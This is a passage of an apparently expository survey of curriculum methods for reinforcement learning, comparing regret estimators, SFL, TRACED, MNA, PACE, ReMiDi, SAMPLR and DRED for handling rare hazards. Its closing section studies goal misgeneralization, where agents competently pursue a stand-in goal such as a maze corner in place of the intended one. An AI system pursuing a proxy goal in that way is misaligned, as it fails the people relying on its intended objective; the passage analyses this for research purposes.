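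Jiang and colleagues, who introduced PVL and MaxMC for robust PLR, acknowledged some of these problems. They replaced the absolute value error because it does not generally correspond to regret and can favour policies with highly variable returns. They called PVL highly biased, since its targets depend on the agent's current policy, and proposed MaxMC to reduce the bias.

### Most of the replayed levels were already solved

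In *No Regrets*, Rutherford, Beukman and colleagues (2024) checked how the scores behave in training, mainly in JaxNav, where a simulated wheeled robot has to reach a goal using laser range readings. Using an agent trained by PLR with MaxMC, they collected 2,500 random levels, spread evenly from those it never solved to those it always solved. They then compared each level's score with the agent's success rate on it.

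MaxMC had a slight positive correlation with success rate. The correlation should be negative, because regret rises with the failure rate on solvable levels with a fixed reward for success. PVL was weakly related to how much the agent could still learn, but it varied so much that many solved levels scored as high as levels the agent solved only sometimes. Rutherford and colleagues suspect that poor value estimates are the cause, because a robot that sees little of the map has trouble predicting its return. This fits the table above, where MaxMC is exact only when the value estimates are exact.

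They conclude that the scores track success rate instead of regret. The correlation they found is too weak to carry that claim alone, but the contents of the replay buffers support it. These are averages over training, from three runs:

| Levels | Average success rate | Average p(1 − p) |
|---|---|---|
| Buffer of PLR with PVL | 85% | 0.01 |
| Buffer of PLR with MaxMC | 84% | 0.02 |
| Buffer of ACCEL with PVL | 94% | 0.01 |
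| Buffer of ACCEL with MaxMC | 97% | 0.01 |
| Levels chosen by p(1 − p) | 59% | 0.22 |

Here p is the agent's success rate on a level, and p(1 − p) is highest, at 0.25, when the agent succeeds half the time. An average of 0.01 means the agent nearly always solved or nearly always failed almost every level in the PLR and ACCEL buffers. Most replay therefore went to levels it had mastered, and much of the rest probably went to levels it could not solve at all.

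Prioritizing levels by regret worked well when the score was accurate. Rutherford and colleagues also trained an agent with an oracle that sampled only solvable levels and scored them by failure rate, 1 − p, which is close to true regret in JaxNav. The agent did as well as one trained with their own method. When unsolvable levels were included, the same score performed poorly because it favoured them.

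### Learnability

Sampling For Learnability (SFL) uses the score p(1 − p), called learnability. The justification is that p is the chance that the agent experiences a success it can learn from, and 1 − p is how much it could still improve. The product is also the variance of an outcome that is 1 with probability p and 0 otherwise.

With the default settings, SFL runs the current policy for 2,000 steps on each of 5,000 random levels, keeps the 1,000 with the highest learnability, trains for 50 updates on a mixture of these and new random levels, then repeats. At JaxNav's batch size, the 50 updates use about 6.6 million steps, while scoring the levels uses 10 million. This is practical in a fast simulator, and in JaxNav SFL took 46 minutes to train, compared with 42 for PLR. On a physical machine, choosing the levels would take more driving than learning from them.

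Rutherford and colleagues also changed how such agents are tested. Earlier studies used a few hand-designed levels, which reveal little about an agent's worst cases. They sampled 10,000 random solvable levels, ran each trained agent ten times on every one, and picked out the α% on which it did worst. They then ran the agent again on those levels and reported the average success rate from this second run, since an agent can do badly on a level the first time just through bad luck. This measure is a version of conditional value at risk (CVaR), a measure used in finance for the average loss in the worst cases.

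In single-agent JaxNav, all the methods had similar success rates over the whole set of levels, but SFL did better on the worst levels across a wide range of α. SFL also did better on the worst levels in mazes, where most methods were about equal on the hand-designed tests.

The test is a step towards measuring what a safety designer needs, but its tail consists of the levels the agent fails most often, regardless of how much harm those failures cause. It also covers only levels that the random generator produces, so it will probably miss a very rare hazard.

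### What learnability does with hazards

Learnability is zero on a level where the agent always crashes, even if braking would prevent the crash. Rutherford and colleagues reasonably defend this for cases where the only reward is for reaching a goal, because an agent that never gets there has nothing to learn from. But if braking late for a hazard reduces the loss from 100 to 60, the agent can learn to brake earlier even if it has never avoided a crash, and SFL would still not select the level.

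An agent that crashes once in 100 attempts has a learnability of 0.0099, the same as one that avoids the crash once in 100 attempts. A designer who can tolerate only one crash in a million attempts would want training to continue, but SFL would fill its buffer with levels the agent solves about half the time. Rutherford and colleagues tried moving the peak of the score away from a success rate of 50%. A peak at 60% worked best, and one at 99% did poorly. They measured success on the worst levels, so the result shows that concentrating on nearly mastered levels is an inefficient way to learn navigation. It does not show whether the extra practice is worthwhile when the last 1% of failures are catastrophic.

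The score also ignores severity. JaxNav's reward includes a penalty of 4 for a collision, but SFL depends only on whether the robot reaches its goal, so hitting a wall counts the same as running out of time. For tasks with more than two outcomes, Rutherford and colleagues suggest, but did not test, using the variance of the return over repeated attempts, which would take severity into account. At one crash in 100, the variance on the icy bend is 0.0099 × 110², or about 120, compared with 0.25 for a harmless maze worth 1 point that the agent solves half the time. But a coin flip worth ±100 would keep a variance of 10,000 however long the agent trained, so the earlier problem with noise would return.

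An agent that always fails a level may need easier versions of it first. Mitsides, Faldor and Cully (2026), in *Dreaming in Code for Curriculum Learning in Open-Ended Worlds*, use a language model to write these versions as code. The model starts from a level that the agent solves at least half the time but whose existing variants the agent nearly always fails, and writes a new variant suited to the agent's current skills. The method then uses learnability to choose which stored levels to replay. In Craftax, a large game world with combat and resource gathering, the average return was 17% higher than with the best earlier method, and agents won some late-game fights that agents trained with earlier methods never won.

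The same approach could build up to a hazard in stages, such as a gentle bend with a little ice before a sharp one. A designer would need to know the hazard in advance, because people choose the method's target environment.

### Counting surprises in the dynamics: TRACED

Cho, Im and colleagues (2025), in *TRACED*, start by splitting the regret of an action into the error in the agent's value estimate, the gap in immediate reward between the best action and the one taken, and the gap in future value. They argue that PVL covers only the value error. Part of the gap in future value comes from not knowing how the world responds to actions, so they train a model to predict the next state and add its average error over the episode:

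estimated regret = PVL + α · (average transition-prediction error)

The weight α here is unrelated to PER's exponent. TRACED also favors levels that seem to help the agent learn other levels. A level's co-learnability is the average drop in estimated regret, one round later, across the levels the agent then replays. TRACED ranks levels by estimated regret plus a multiple of co-learnability, and otherwise follows ACCEL. Co-learnability is a rough measure because every level in a round shares the credit, whichever of them caused the improvement.

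After 10,000 updates each, TRACED's solve rate on 12 unseen mazes was 22% higher than ACCEL's (in relative terms), with about 6% more computing time. TRACED's results at that point matched or beat ACCEL's after 20,000 updates, which took ACCEL almost twice as long. Cho and colleagues also report better results than earlier methods on walking courses for a simulated two-legged robot.

TRACED could give a new hazard some of the priority that it lacks under PVL. If a car slides off an icy bend where the model predicted that it would turn, the prediction error raises the level's score even though the return was worse than expected. This bonus depends on how unexpected the motion was, not how much damage it did, so a harmless gust of wind could raise the score as much. The bonus also disappears once the model has learned what ice does, even if the agent still crashes. The maze and walking tests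 measured how well agents handled unfamiliar levels, not whether TRACED selects harmful ones.

### Counting disappointments: Maximised Negative Advantage

Mead, Lacerda and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Regret Approximation for Unsupervised Dynamic Environment Generation*, object to PVL because, as the icy bend illustrates, a difficult level should usually go worse than the agent expected, not better. They object to MaxMC because it needs at least one good attempt, which is unlikely on the hardest levels.

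Their score, Maximised Negative Advantage (MNA), looks for the most promising point in an episode and measures how far the agent fell from it. Let U_m be the rewards collected over m steps from step t, plus the value estimate of the state reached, with the usual discounts. For a stretch of n steps,

G_t^(n) = max(U_0, U_1, …, U_n) − U_n

If the value estimates are right and the environment is deterministic, the best policy could have earned at least the maximum, so the difference is a lower bound on regret. MNA averages G over stretches of different lengths, giving longer ones less weight, and then averages the result over all steps of the episode.

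On the icy bend, an agent that predicts 10 until it crashes has a maximum of 10 and an outcome of −100. The difference is 110 for any stretch that includes the crash, whereas PVL is 0. An outcome 110 better than predicted would add nothing to MNA, because the maximum would then be the outcome itself. Of the scores covered here, MNA has the sign that best fits hazards.

MNA's last step removes much of this advantage. Overestimated values could give impossible levels a high score, so Mead and colleagues set the score to zero if the agent has never solved the level. The crash on the first visit therefore scores zero. MNA would favour the icy bend only after the agent had got round it and then crashed unexpectedly. If the agent always crashes and predicts the crash, G is close to zero even without this step. Chance also inflates the score, because the lower bound assumes a deterministic environment,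 so an unlucky outcome counts as a mistake.

Mead and colleagues combine MNA with a new generator, Dynamic Environment Generation (DEGen). Unlike PAIRED's generator, DEGen builds each part of the maze only when the agent is about to see it. It can therefore receive a reward for each part based on what the agent did there, and it makes no choices about corners the agent does not visit.

Their most relevant test for rare hazards adds a key and a locked door to the maze. In most random levels, the agent can ignore the door and walk to the goal. Only a small fraction of levels, the hardest ones, require it to fetch the key. The table shows average success rates on eight unseen mazes, over eight runs. All the test mazes in the last column require the key.

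| Method | Ordinary mazes | Mazes that need a key |
|---|---|---|
| Domain randomization | 76% | 52% |
| SFL | 88% | 68% |
| PLR with PVL | 75% | 3% |
| PLR with MaxMC | 83% | 29% |
| PLR with MNA | 92% | 84% |
| ACCEL with PVL | 87% | 45% |
| ACCEL with MaxMC | 86% | 72% |
| ACCEL with MNA | 91% | 90% |
| DEGen with MNA | 96% | 93% |

Prioritizing levels with a poor score did worse than not prioritizing them. PLR with PVL solved 3% of the key mazes, compared with 52% for domain randomization. Changing only the score raised PLR to 84%. On levels of 21 × 21 squares, where random generation rarely produces a useful maze, DEGen solved 80%, PLR 43% and ACCEL 31%, all using MNA. Training with DEGen took about four times as long as with PLR or ACCEL.

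In Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing boxes into place, PLR and ACCEL did better with MaxMC than with MNA, and SFL solved almost nothing. Mead and colleagues suggest that MNA is most useful when difficult levels are a small share of the solvable ones, as in the key mazes. In Sokoban, most random levels are impossible and many of the rest are already hard. Rare hazards on ordinary roads would resemble the key mazes more. But the agents in these tests received a reward only for finishing the level, so the results show that MNA finds rare difficult levels and don't show whether it finds rare harmful ones.

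### Measuring how much the agent changes: PACE

Yuan, Yin and colleagues (2026), in *PACE*, do not estimate regret. After the agent plays a new level, PACE makes a trial update to the policy, measures how far the parameters θ moved, and discards the update. The score is

S = (1/α) · ‖θ_new − θ_old‖²

where α is now the size of the update step. The reasoning takes two lines. For a small step, the improvement on the level is about the gradient of the return multiplied by the change in the parameters. If the step follows the gradient, the gradient is the change divided by α, so the improvement is the squared change divided by α. Yuan and colleagues say that this idealized argument motivates the score but does not describe real training exactly.

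On unseen mazes, PACE's average success rate was 96.4%, excluding the best and worst quarters of the results, compared with 80.8% for the strongest earlier method. Its optimality gap, which measures how far all the results together fall short of a target, was 17.2%, compared with 29.9%. Such a large gap alongside a trimmed average of 96.4% suggests that the worst quarter of the results, which matters most for safety, was still much poorer. PACE also came first on Craftax.

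An unexpected crash would normally produce a large update, so PACE could rank a new hazard highly before any attempt has succeeded, which MaxMC and MNA cannot do. However, a large update does not always mean a large improvement. The gradient from one episode is the true gradient plus noise, and its expected squared size is the squared size of the true gradient plus the variance of the noise. Harmless random rewards add to this variance, so they can raise the score. A crash that the agent already predicts would cause only a small update, so PACE would give it a low score, as the other methods would.

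None of these three papers labelled levels by harm and counted how often each score selected the harmful ones. Judging from the formulas, I think PACE is the most likely to select a hazard when the agent first meets it, and MNA is the most likely to keep selecting one that the agent only sometimes avoids. Neither would help with a crash that the agent already expects every time.

### When the regret is real but the agent can't reduce it

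Even a perfect estimate of regret would not solve every problem, because some regret cannot be removed. *Refining Minimax Regret for Unsupervised Environment Design* (Beukman, Coward and colleagues, 2024) describes two T-shaped mazes that look identical to the agent. The goal is on the left in one and on the right in the other, and the reward is +1 for the correct choice and −1 for the wrong one. The agent can do no better than guess, which gives an average return of 0 and a regret of 1 on each maze. The level space also includes ordinary mazes with a reward of 0.9, so their regret is never more than 0.9.

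A teacher that maximizes regret will therefore keep showing the agent the T-mazes forever, although the agent has nothing left to learn from them, and may never show it an ordinary maze. Beukman and colleagues call this regret stagnation. The resulting policy still satisfies minimax regret, because that rule does not distinguish between a policy that can also solve ordinary mazes and one that cannot.

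The scores used in practice also have this problem. While the agent guesses at random, MaxMC gives each T-maze a score of 1, which is its true regret. PVL averages 0.5, and learnability is at its maximum of 0.25.

A hazard can also cause stagnation. In the earlier precaution example, the agent could not tell which levels contained the hazard, and its largest regret could not fall below about 4.98. Suppose the level space also contains a visible hazard, such as a pothole, with a penalty of 4 whenever the agent drives into it. A teacher that maximizes regret will not select the pothole levels, because the invisible hazard always produces higher regret. The agent handles the invisible hazard as well as possible but never learns to steer around the pothole.

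Beukman and colleagues propose solving the problem in stages. The first stage finds a minimax regret policy as before. Each later stage fixes the agent's behaviour in every situation that could arise on the levels the teacher has already chosen, removes those levels, and minimizes the largest regret on the rest, until the teacher has covered all the levels. They prove that the agent keeps its original guarantee and that no stage raises the worst regret on the remaining levels. In the example, the teacher would move on to the pothole once the agent had learned the best response to the invisible hazard.

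The ReMiDi algorithm approximates this by training the agent on several buffers of levels, each for a fixed time. It excludes a level from a later buffer if everything the agent experiences on that level could also have happened on a level in an earlier buffer. If only part of the experience overlaps, it trains the agent on the rest.

The experiments compared ReMiDi with robust PLR, using true regret as the score in both. In the maze test, robust PLR trained almost entirely on T-mazes and did poorly on ordinary mazes, while ReMiDi went on to train on other mazes and did better. In another test, the agent had to pull the correct lever out of 64, and the rewards were ten times larger when the answer was hidden. When it was hidden, both methods chose correctly about once in 64 attempts, which is the best possible. When it was visible, ReMiDi always chose correctly, but robust PLR failed because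 it had hardly ever trained on such levels.

The same thing happened with four simulated robots that had to walk forward, when the teacher could choose a guessing game with large rewards instead:

| Robot | Robust PLR | ReMiDi |
|---|---|---|
| Ant | −50 | 257 |
| Half-cheetah | −19 | 321 |
| Hopper | 67 | 193 |
| Walker | 126 | 344 |

Beukman and colleagues built these environments to cause stagnation, which they say has not been a major problem in many earlier benchmarks. One reason is that a single policy can often do well on every level. Another is that the usual estimates of regret are too inaccurate for the teacher to settle on the highest-regret levels. Better estimators could therefore make stagnation more common.

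ReMiDi has to determine whether an experience could have occurred on an earlier set of levels. Beukman and colleagues could compute this exactly in their test environments, but doing so may be impractical elsewhere. ReMiDi also switches buffers after a fixed time, whether or not the agent has finished learning. If the agent has only partly learned how to respond to an invisible hazard by then, ReMiDi stops training it on situations that look the same.

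## Does a hazard-heavy curriculum make the agent misjudge how common hazards are?

It can, if the agent cannot see the hazard. A car that cannot tell icy roads from dry ones has to choose one speed for both, and the best speed depends on how often roads are icy. If half of its training roads have ice but only one real road in a hundred does, the car learns to drive very slowly even on dry roads. In *Grounding Aleatoric Uncertainty for Unsupervised Environment Design*, Jiang, Dennis and colleagues (2022) call this problem curriculum-induced covariate shift and propose a way to correct it. The curriculum is the changing mixture of levels that the teacher selects.

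### When the shift does no harm

Suppose a frost light on the dashboard comes on for 90% of icy roads and 5% of dry ones. Real roads are icy 1% of the time, and the curriculum's roads are icy 50% of the time. An agent that learns perfectly from each mixture will estimate the risk of ice as follows:

| What the agent can observe | Trained at the true rate | Trained on the curriculum |
|---|---|---|
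| Nothing relevant | 1% | 50% |
| The frost light is off | 0.1% | 10% |
| The frost light is on | 15% | 95% |
| Ice in plain view | 100% | 100% |

Suppose driving slowly lowers the return by 5 and avoids an average loss of 100 on an icy road, so it is worthwhile when the risk of ice is above 5%. The agent trained at the true rate slows down when the light is on or ice is visible. The agent trained on the curriculum also slows down when the light is off, which lowers the return by 5 to avoid an average loss of 0.1. The curriculum multiplies the odds of ice by 99 in every row, just as oversampled failures inflated the odds in the two-buffer safety critics. This changes the agent's estimate unless what it observes makes it certain whether there is ice.

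The general argument uses Bayes' rule. Let τ be the agent's history, meaning everything it has observed and done so far in the episode. The probability that it is on level θ is proportional to

P(θ) · P(τ | θ)

which is how common the level is, times how likely that level is to produce this history. A curriculum changes only P(θ). If just one level could have produced the history, its probability is 1 whatever P(θ) was, so the best action stays the same. Agents that train to reach a stated goal escape the problem for this reason, because they observe the goal.

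When several levels are consistent with what the agent has observed so far, the features that differ between them are called aleatoric parameters. Whether a feature is aleatoric can change during an episode. For example, a driving agent does not know whether there is ice ahead until the car reaches it. If a curriculum changes how often such a feature occurs, it can change the best policy.

The argument also requires the curriculum to include every level that occurs in deployment. Jiang and colleagues assume that it does. If it doesn't, an agent can do badly on a fully visible hazard because it never trained on that kind of hazard.

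### Apples and bananas

Jiang and colleagues first demonstrated the problem in a game where the agent passes through up to eight rooms, kicking open locked doors, and then eats either an apple or a banana. Only one fruit is correct on each level, and nothing reveals which. A correct apple is worth 3 and a correct banana 10, and the apple is correct on 70% of levels. Always eating the apple therefore earns 0.7 × 3 = 2.1 on average, and always eating the banana earns 0.3 × 10 = 3.0. The banana is the better choice even though it is usually wrong. A curriculum that changes the mixture can reverse this:

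| Share of levels where the apple is correct | Always apple | Always banana |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.5 | 5.0 |
| 70% (true rate) | 2.1 | 3.0 |
| 77% | 2.3 | 2.3 |
| 90% | 2.7 | 1.0 |

Maximizing regret pushes the teacher to keep changing the mixture of levels. An agent that always eats the banana has a regret of 3 on apple levels and 0 on banana levels, so the teacher selects apple levels. Once the agent switches to apples, its regret on banana levels is 10, and the teacher selects those. As with the two identical-looking T-mazes, some regret is unavoidable. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) splits the expected regret over a mixture of levels into the shortfall from the best policy for that mixture and the regret that remains even under that policy. At the true rate, always eating the apple has an expected regret of 3.0, made up of a shortfall of 0.9, which the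 agent could remove, and an unavoidable 2.1.

If training settled at the minimax regret solution, the agent would eat the apple 3 times in 13 and earn about 2.8 at the true rate, only 0.2 below the best possible. In the experiment, training did not settle. The share of apple levels swung widely under Robust PLR, which trains only on replayed high-regret levels, and after 200 million steps its agents had the lowest returns of any method. *Training Stability under Adaptive Curricula* (2026) describes the wider difficulty of training a value network when its targets change with the curriculum as well as with the policy.

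Domain randomization kept the fruit at its true rate, but its return levelled off at about 1.0 because the agent had trouble getting through the rooms. The method that worked, which Jiang and colleagues call naive grounding, let robust PLR choose the rooms but redrew the correct fruit at the true rate each time. Its agents solved levels with more rooms and learned to eat the banana whenever they reached the end. Robust PLR did less harm when the true apple rate was 50% or 30%, because the curriculum then had to shift the mix of fruit further to reverse the best choice.

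### SAMPLR: practise on the icy road, learn from the likely one

Fixing the frequency works for the fruit because the hidden feature matters only at the last step. Ice affects the whole drive, and an agent that meets ice only at its natural rate gets little practice at handling it. Sample-Matched PLR, or SAMPLR, keeps the extra icy roads but changes what the agent learns from each step:

1. Robust PLR selects a level with a high score, and the car drives on it.
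2. At each step, the algorithm computes the probability of each possible arrangement of ice from the deployment frequencies and the agent's history.
3. It copies the car's exact physical state into a second simulator and redraws the ice ahead from those probabilities.
4. The agent chooses an action, and the second simulator produces the reward r′ and the next state. Jiang and colleagues call this a fictitious transition.
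5. The agent learns from the TD error of the fictitious transition, and the same errors give the level its score.

In their driving task, each track has its own ice rate, drawn from a distribution that averages 1 in 16, and every tile of the track is icy with that probability. After the car has crossed N₊ icy tiles and N₋ clear ones, the probability that the next tile is icy is

(1 + N₊) / (16 + N₊ + N₋)

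Suppose the teacher selects a track with 60% ice, and six of the first ten tiles are icy. The formula gives a 7/26 chance, or 27%, that the next tile is icy. The car is driving on a very icy road, which it would seldom do under random sampling, but it learns as if the chance of ice were 27%. That is the right estimate for a real car with the same experience. If the first ten tiles were all clear, the estimate would be 1/26, or about 4%.

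SAMPLR takes this idea from Off-Belief Learning, a method for training cooperating agents. Off-Belief Learning replaces real transitions with ones that would have occurred if the partner had followed a known policy, so the agents can't develop a private code. In SAMPLR, the teacher takes the place of the partner, and the agent learns as if the teacher had chosen hidden features at their real frequencies.

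### What the theorem promises

A policy can choose a different action after every history. If it makes the best choice after each one, given the true probabilities, how often training visited each history doesn't matter, as long as training visited it. Jiang and colleagues use this to show that a policy trained to optimality on fictitious transitions is also optimal at the deployment frequencies, for every history that training covers.

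Their main theorem also accounts for the teacher, which picks the levels where the agent's regret is highest. If the agent's average return on those levels is within ε of the best possible, its return is within ε of the best on every level. Ordinary training gives a weaker guarantee, because an agent within 1 point of the best average return could still lose 1,000 points on 1 level in 1,000.

"Best" here means the best an agent could do with the information it has, judged by the true probabilities. Minimax regret instead compares the agent with a policy suited to the particular level. In the earlier precaution example, where the hazard is invisible and occurs once in 1,000 episodes, SAMPLR's agent skips the precaution, while the minimax regret agent takes it. SAMPLR therefore removes some of the caution that a safety designer may have wanted from regret-based training.

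The result also depends on the frequency the designer supplies. If the hazard really occurs once in 100 episodes but the designer enters 1 in 1,000, the agent skips the precaution and loses an average of 10 per episode, compared with 5 for taking it. Jiang and colleagues warn that a biased estimate of the true distribution will produce a biased policy. They suggest learning unknown frequencies from real samples, but samples give the least information about the rarest hazards.

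SAMPLR also needs a simulator that can return to an exact physical state. Without one, Jiang and colleagues propose learning a model of the environment, but they leave this for future work. In the driving task, running the second simulator raised training time from 24 to 42 hours.

### What each correction keeps of the extra practice

| Method | Extra practice that remains | What the designer must know or have |
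|---|---|---|
| Fixing the frequency | Visible features, such as sharp bends, but not hidden hazards | A way to draw hidden features at their true rates |
| Importance weights | All selected levels, but each oversampled hazard counts for less | The probability of each level, both in deployment and in the curriculum |
| SAMPLR | The situations that hidden hazards lead to, at full weight | True frequencies and a resettable simulator |

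All three target the average return when hazards are as common as they are in deployment, so all three lead to skipping the precaution. They differ in how well the agent learns to cope with the hazard when it occurs.

Jiang and colleagues did not test importance weights. They mention OFFER, which uses weights to correct its oversampling of rare conditions, but set it aside because it maximizes average return for a single environment setting rather than robustness across all settings. Weighting is also impractical for levels with many hidden features, because each level's weight is the product of many factors. Suppose a track has 20 tiles, and each tile has a 5% chance of being icy in reality but a 40% chance in the curriculum. Each icy tile contributes a factor of 0.05/0.4 = 0.125, and each clear tile a factor of 0.95/0.6 = 1.58. A typical curriculum track with eight icy tiles gets a weight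 of about 0.000015, while a track with no ice gets about 9,800. The average weight is 1, but the average squared weight is about 3,800, so by the usual measure roughly 3,800 weighted tracks carry as much information as one unweighted track.

Weighting each step separately would reduce this problem. PER's annealed weights avoid it because each one corrects the draw of a single stored transition. Whole levels are also harder to weight because PLR's chance of selecting a level depends on which levels it happened to find and store, which makes the curriculum's true probability hard to calculate. SAMPLR avoids weights altogether by redrawing the uncertain part of the next step.

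The correction can still fall short when the network is too small or has no memory. If the network can't distinguish two histories, it gives the same output for both, and that output depends partly on how often the curriculum produces each one. The proof by Jiang and colleagues assumes that the agent can act on its whole history, but the driving network they describe takes a single image at each step and has no recurrent memory. It cannot count the icy tiles it has passed, so the extra icy drives may still have made it somewhat more cautious than it should be in theory.

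### Driving on black ice

The driving task has invisible ice on which the car can neither accelerate nor brake. Agents trained for 5 million steps on random tracks and then drove longer copies of Formula 1 tracks they had not trained on. The table below shows average returns over ten runs, except for the second column, which gives the share of tracks that would be at least that icy under the assumed deployment distribution.

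| Ice on the test track | How rare | Domain randomization | Robust PLR | Fixed frequency | SAMPLR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deployment frequency | typical | 581 | 543 | 618 | 616 |
| 20% | 1 in 28 | 332 | 323 | 363 | 393 |
| 40% | 1 in 2,100 | 95 | 43 | 75 | 195 |
| 60% | 1 in 930,000 | −76 | −115 | −79 | −1 |
| 80% | 1 in 30 billion | −131 | −151 | −139 | −111 |

At the deployment frequency, SAMPLR performed as well as fixing the ice rate, so the extra ice in its training did not make the agent too cautious. At 40% ice, fixing the ice rate was no better than random sampling, but SAMPLR earned twice as much as either. Jiang and colleagues report that SAMPLR's advantage is statistically significant at 40%, 60% and 80% ice. This is the clearest evidence that practice on an oversampled hidden hazard can help with rare conditions without lowering average performance.

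Robust PLR came last in every row. Although it is meant to find levels where the agent falls short, it exposed the agent to less ice per tile driven than random sampling did, so too much ice in training doesn't explain the result. Jiang and colleagues had expected its agents to be too pessimistic or too optimistic about ice, and the exposure data suggest they were too optimistic.

Their explanation is that regret grows with the return a level allows. A good driver can earn a lot on a clear track, so a mediocre agent can fall far short there. On a track covered in ice, even the best driver earns little, so the gap between drivers is smaller. The reward function contributes to this because it gives points for each new tile and subtracts a little for each step, with no separate penalty for leaving the road. A large crash penalty could raise the regret on icy tracks where careful driving would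 prevent a crash.

The algorithm's regret estimate may also have contributed. These runs used positive value loss, which counts only the steps that went better than the agent predicted. An agent that expects some ice does better than predicted on a track with none, so clear tracks score higher even if the true regret is higher on icy ones. SAMPLR uses the same score but computes it from fictitious transitions, where the ice ahead comes from the agent's history and the deployment frequencies, not the track itself. SAMPLR exposed the agent to more ice than random sampling did, which is consistent with this explanation, but the experiment does not separate the two causes.

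Robust PLR ranked below domain randomization, but the gap between them is uncertain. It is 38 points at deployment frequency, with standard errors of 21 and 23, and 52 points at 40% ice, with standard errors of about 40. Robust PLR also scored about 75 points below the two corrected methods at deployment frequency, and that gap is more certain. Both corrected methods took half as many training updates as domain randomization, because robust PLR and its variants use half of their driving only to score new levels.

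SAMPLR had favourable conditions, because the second simulator was a perfect copy of the first and the algorithm had access to the exact distribution of ice. Jiang and colleagues also tuned the training settings for all the methods on three of the Formula 1 tracks at 20% ice, so the test conditions were not entirely new. Even the best agent earned less than a third as much reward at 40% ice as at deployment frequency, and the results do not include how often the cars left the road.

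### Later attempts to keep a curriculum realistic

Later work has mostly tried to keep whole levels realistic instead of correcting hidden features one step at a time. In *DRED*, Garcin, Doran and colleagues (2024) object that SAMPLR needs direct access to the true distribution, which a designer rarely has. Their method trains a generative model on a limited sample of real levels to produce more like them. The agent then trains on a mixture of real and generated levels, mostly real ones at first.

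The ShiftGap measures the harm from a shifted curriculum. It is the agent's average return on levels as the curriculum mixes them, minus its average return when every training level counts equally. In the Procgen game Miner, an agent trained with prioritized level replay did well on its own mixture of levels but worse than a uniformly trained agent on the whole training set. More training levels did not raise the prioritized agent's test scores.

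Their main test was a grid world in which the agent sees only the squares next to it and has to find a hidden goal. In the target levels, moss is common near the goal and lava is common far from it. The simulator can also build levels where this pattern is absent or reversed, and including them in a curriculum makes moss a less reliable clue. As with the frost light, the value of a clue depends on the mixture of levels. DRED trained on 512 sample levels and earned 1.2 times the return of the next best method on new levels of the same kind. On unusual levels that the training sample was very unlikely to contain, its average return over the middle half of the results was more than three times that of the next best method. ACCEL edits high-regret levels, and its levels drifted away from the target levels even when Garcin and colleagues started it from the same 512.

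These results show that a curriculum can add variety without losing the patterns an agent relies on. They are less reassuring about rare hazards. If a hazard occurs in 1 level out of 1,000, a sample of 512 levels has a 60% chance of containing none, and the generative model then has no example to learn from. DRED also stores a generated level only if the agent has solved it, so a new level with a hazard that always defeats the agent never enters its buffer.

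In *Grounded Curriculum Learning*, Wang, Xu and colleagues (2024) train robots to drive through cluttered spaces. With a fixed probability, a teacher algorithm picks a task from a set of real ones; otherwise it generates a task with high regret. The trained robot reached its goal without a collision in about 82% of trials. They report a success rate 6.8% higher than that of an earlier automatic curriculum and 6.5% higher than that of one designed by experts. The comparison averages three runs, and the "real" tasks came from a benchmark's environment generator, not the real world. *GACL* (2025) keeps the same mixing rule.

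Mixing in real tasks keeps the training relevant but does not bring a hidden hazard back to its true frequency. If the hazard occurs in 0.1% of real tasks and 10% of generated ones, it occurs in about 5% of an even mixture, 50 times the true rate. ReMiDi, the staged method of Beukman and colleagues, does not correct the frequency either, so its agent would keep taking the precaution in the precaution example.

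## Do rare, consequential situations come up more often under regret prioritization?

In the black-ice experiment, robust PLR showed the agent less ice than random sampling did. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* tested the question more directly and mostly found the opposite. It varied how often a rare but important kind of level appeared, from 1 in 10 down to 1 in 100,000, and recorded how often each method selected it. Regret-based methods usually selected it far more often than it occurred naturally, but they failed when the regret estimate was poor or when the rare levels were too scarce to find and build on.

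### Levels that reveal the wrong goal

Goal misgeneralization happens when an agent stays competent in a new situation but pursues the wrong goal. For example, if a mouse trains in mazes where the cheese is almost always in the top-left corner, going to the corner earns nearly the same reward as going to the cheese, so the mouse may learn to do either. If the cheese is later somewhere else, a mouse that learned to go to the corner will walk there efficiently and ignore the cheese.

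Only some training levels can expose an agent that pursues the stand-in goal instead of the intended one. On an ordinary level, every policy that is best for the stand-in goal is also best for the intended goal, so the reward never discourages this mistake. On a revealing level, at least one policy that is best for the stand-in goal falls short on the intended goal by more than some amount C. The share is the fraction of training levels that are revealing.

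Revealing levels resemble rare hazards because a habit that works almost everywhere fails in them. The designer does not need to know in advance which levels these are. However, the mouse loses only a reward in these levels, whereas a real hazard can cause damage.

### Why average return can hide the failure

The study proves two theorems about agents trained to nearly the best possible score. The first covers agents trained for average return, with returns between 0 and 1. If the share is no larger than the gap that training leaves, some policy within that gap of the best score pursues the stand-in goal everywhere.

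Suppose 1 in 1,000 training levels is revealing and training stops once the agent is within 0.01 of the best average. A mouse that always goes to the corner loses at most 1 on each revealing level, or at most 0.001 on average, so it meets this threshold. If every level after deployment is revealing, the same mouse loses more than C on average. The theorem shows only that such a policy can meet the threshold, not that training will produce it.

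The second theorem covers minimax regret. If the agent's largest regret is within 0.01 of the smallest achievable, its average return is within 0.01 of the best on any mixture of levels in the level space. The proof has two steps:

1. The agent's regret on the deployment mixture cannot exceed its largest regret over all mixtures.
2. If the agent can see the whole level, one policy can act perfectly on every level, so the smallest achievable largest regret is 0. The agent's largest regret is therefore at most 0.01.

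If the agent cannot see the whole level, the bound grows by the regret that no policy can avoid, which is about 4.98 in the precaution example. The bound also loosens in proportion if the teacher fails to find the levels with the highest regret.

The two theorems use the same gap, but closing it is much harder for regret because the agent has to handle every rare level. The second theorem assumes that training has already achieved this. It also assumes that the designer can train the agent on revealing levels and that the reward is correct there, which, according to the study, may not hold in unusual cases.

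### Three grid worlds

The experiments used three kinds of 13 × 13 maze. The last column gives the approximate share at which domain randomization began to produce agents that pursued the intended goal.

| World | Ordinary level | Revealing level | Stand-in goal | Share needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cheese in the Corner | Cheese in the top-left corner | Cheese anywhere | Go to the corner | 10% |
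| Cheese on a Dish | Cheese on the dish | Cheese and dish apart | Go to the dish | 1% |
| Keys and Chests | 3 keys, 10 chests | 10 keys, 3 chests | Collect keys | 10% |

In Keys and Chests, the mouse earns a reward of 1 for each chest it opens and uses up a key each time. Collecting every key is a good habit when keys are scarce, but with ten keys and three chests, it makes the mouse take long detours.

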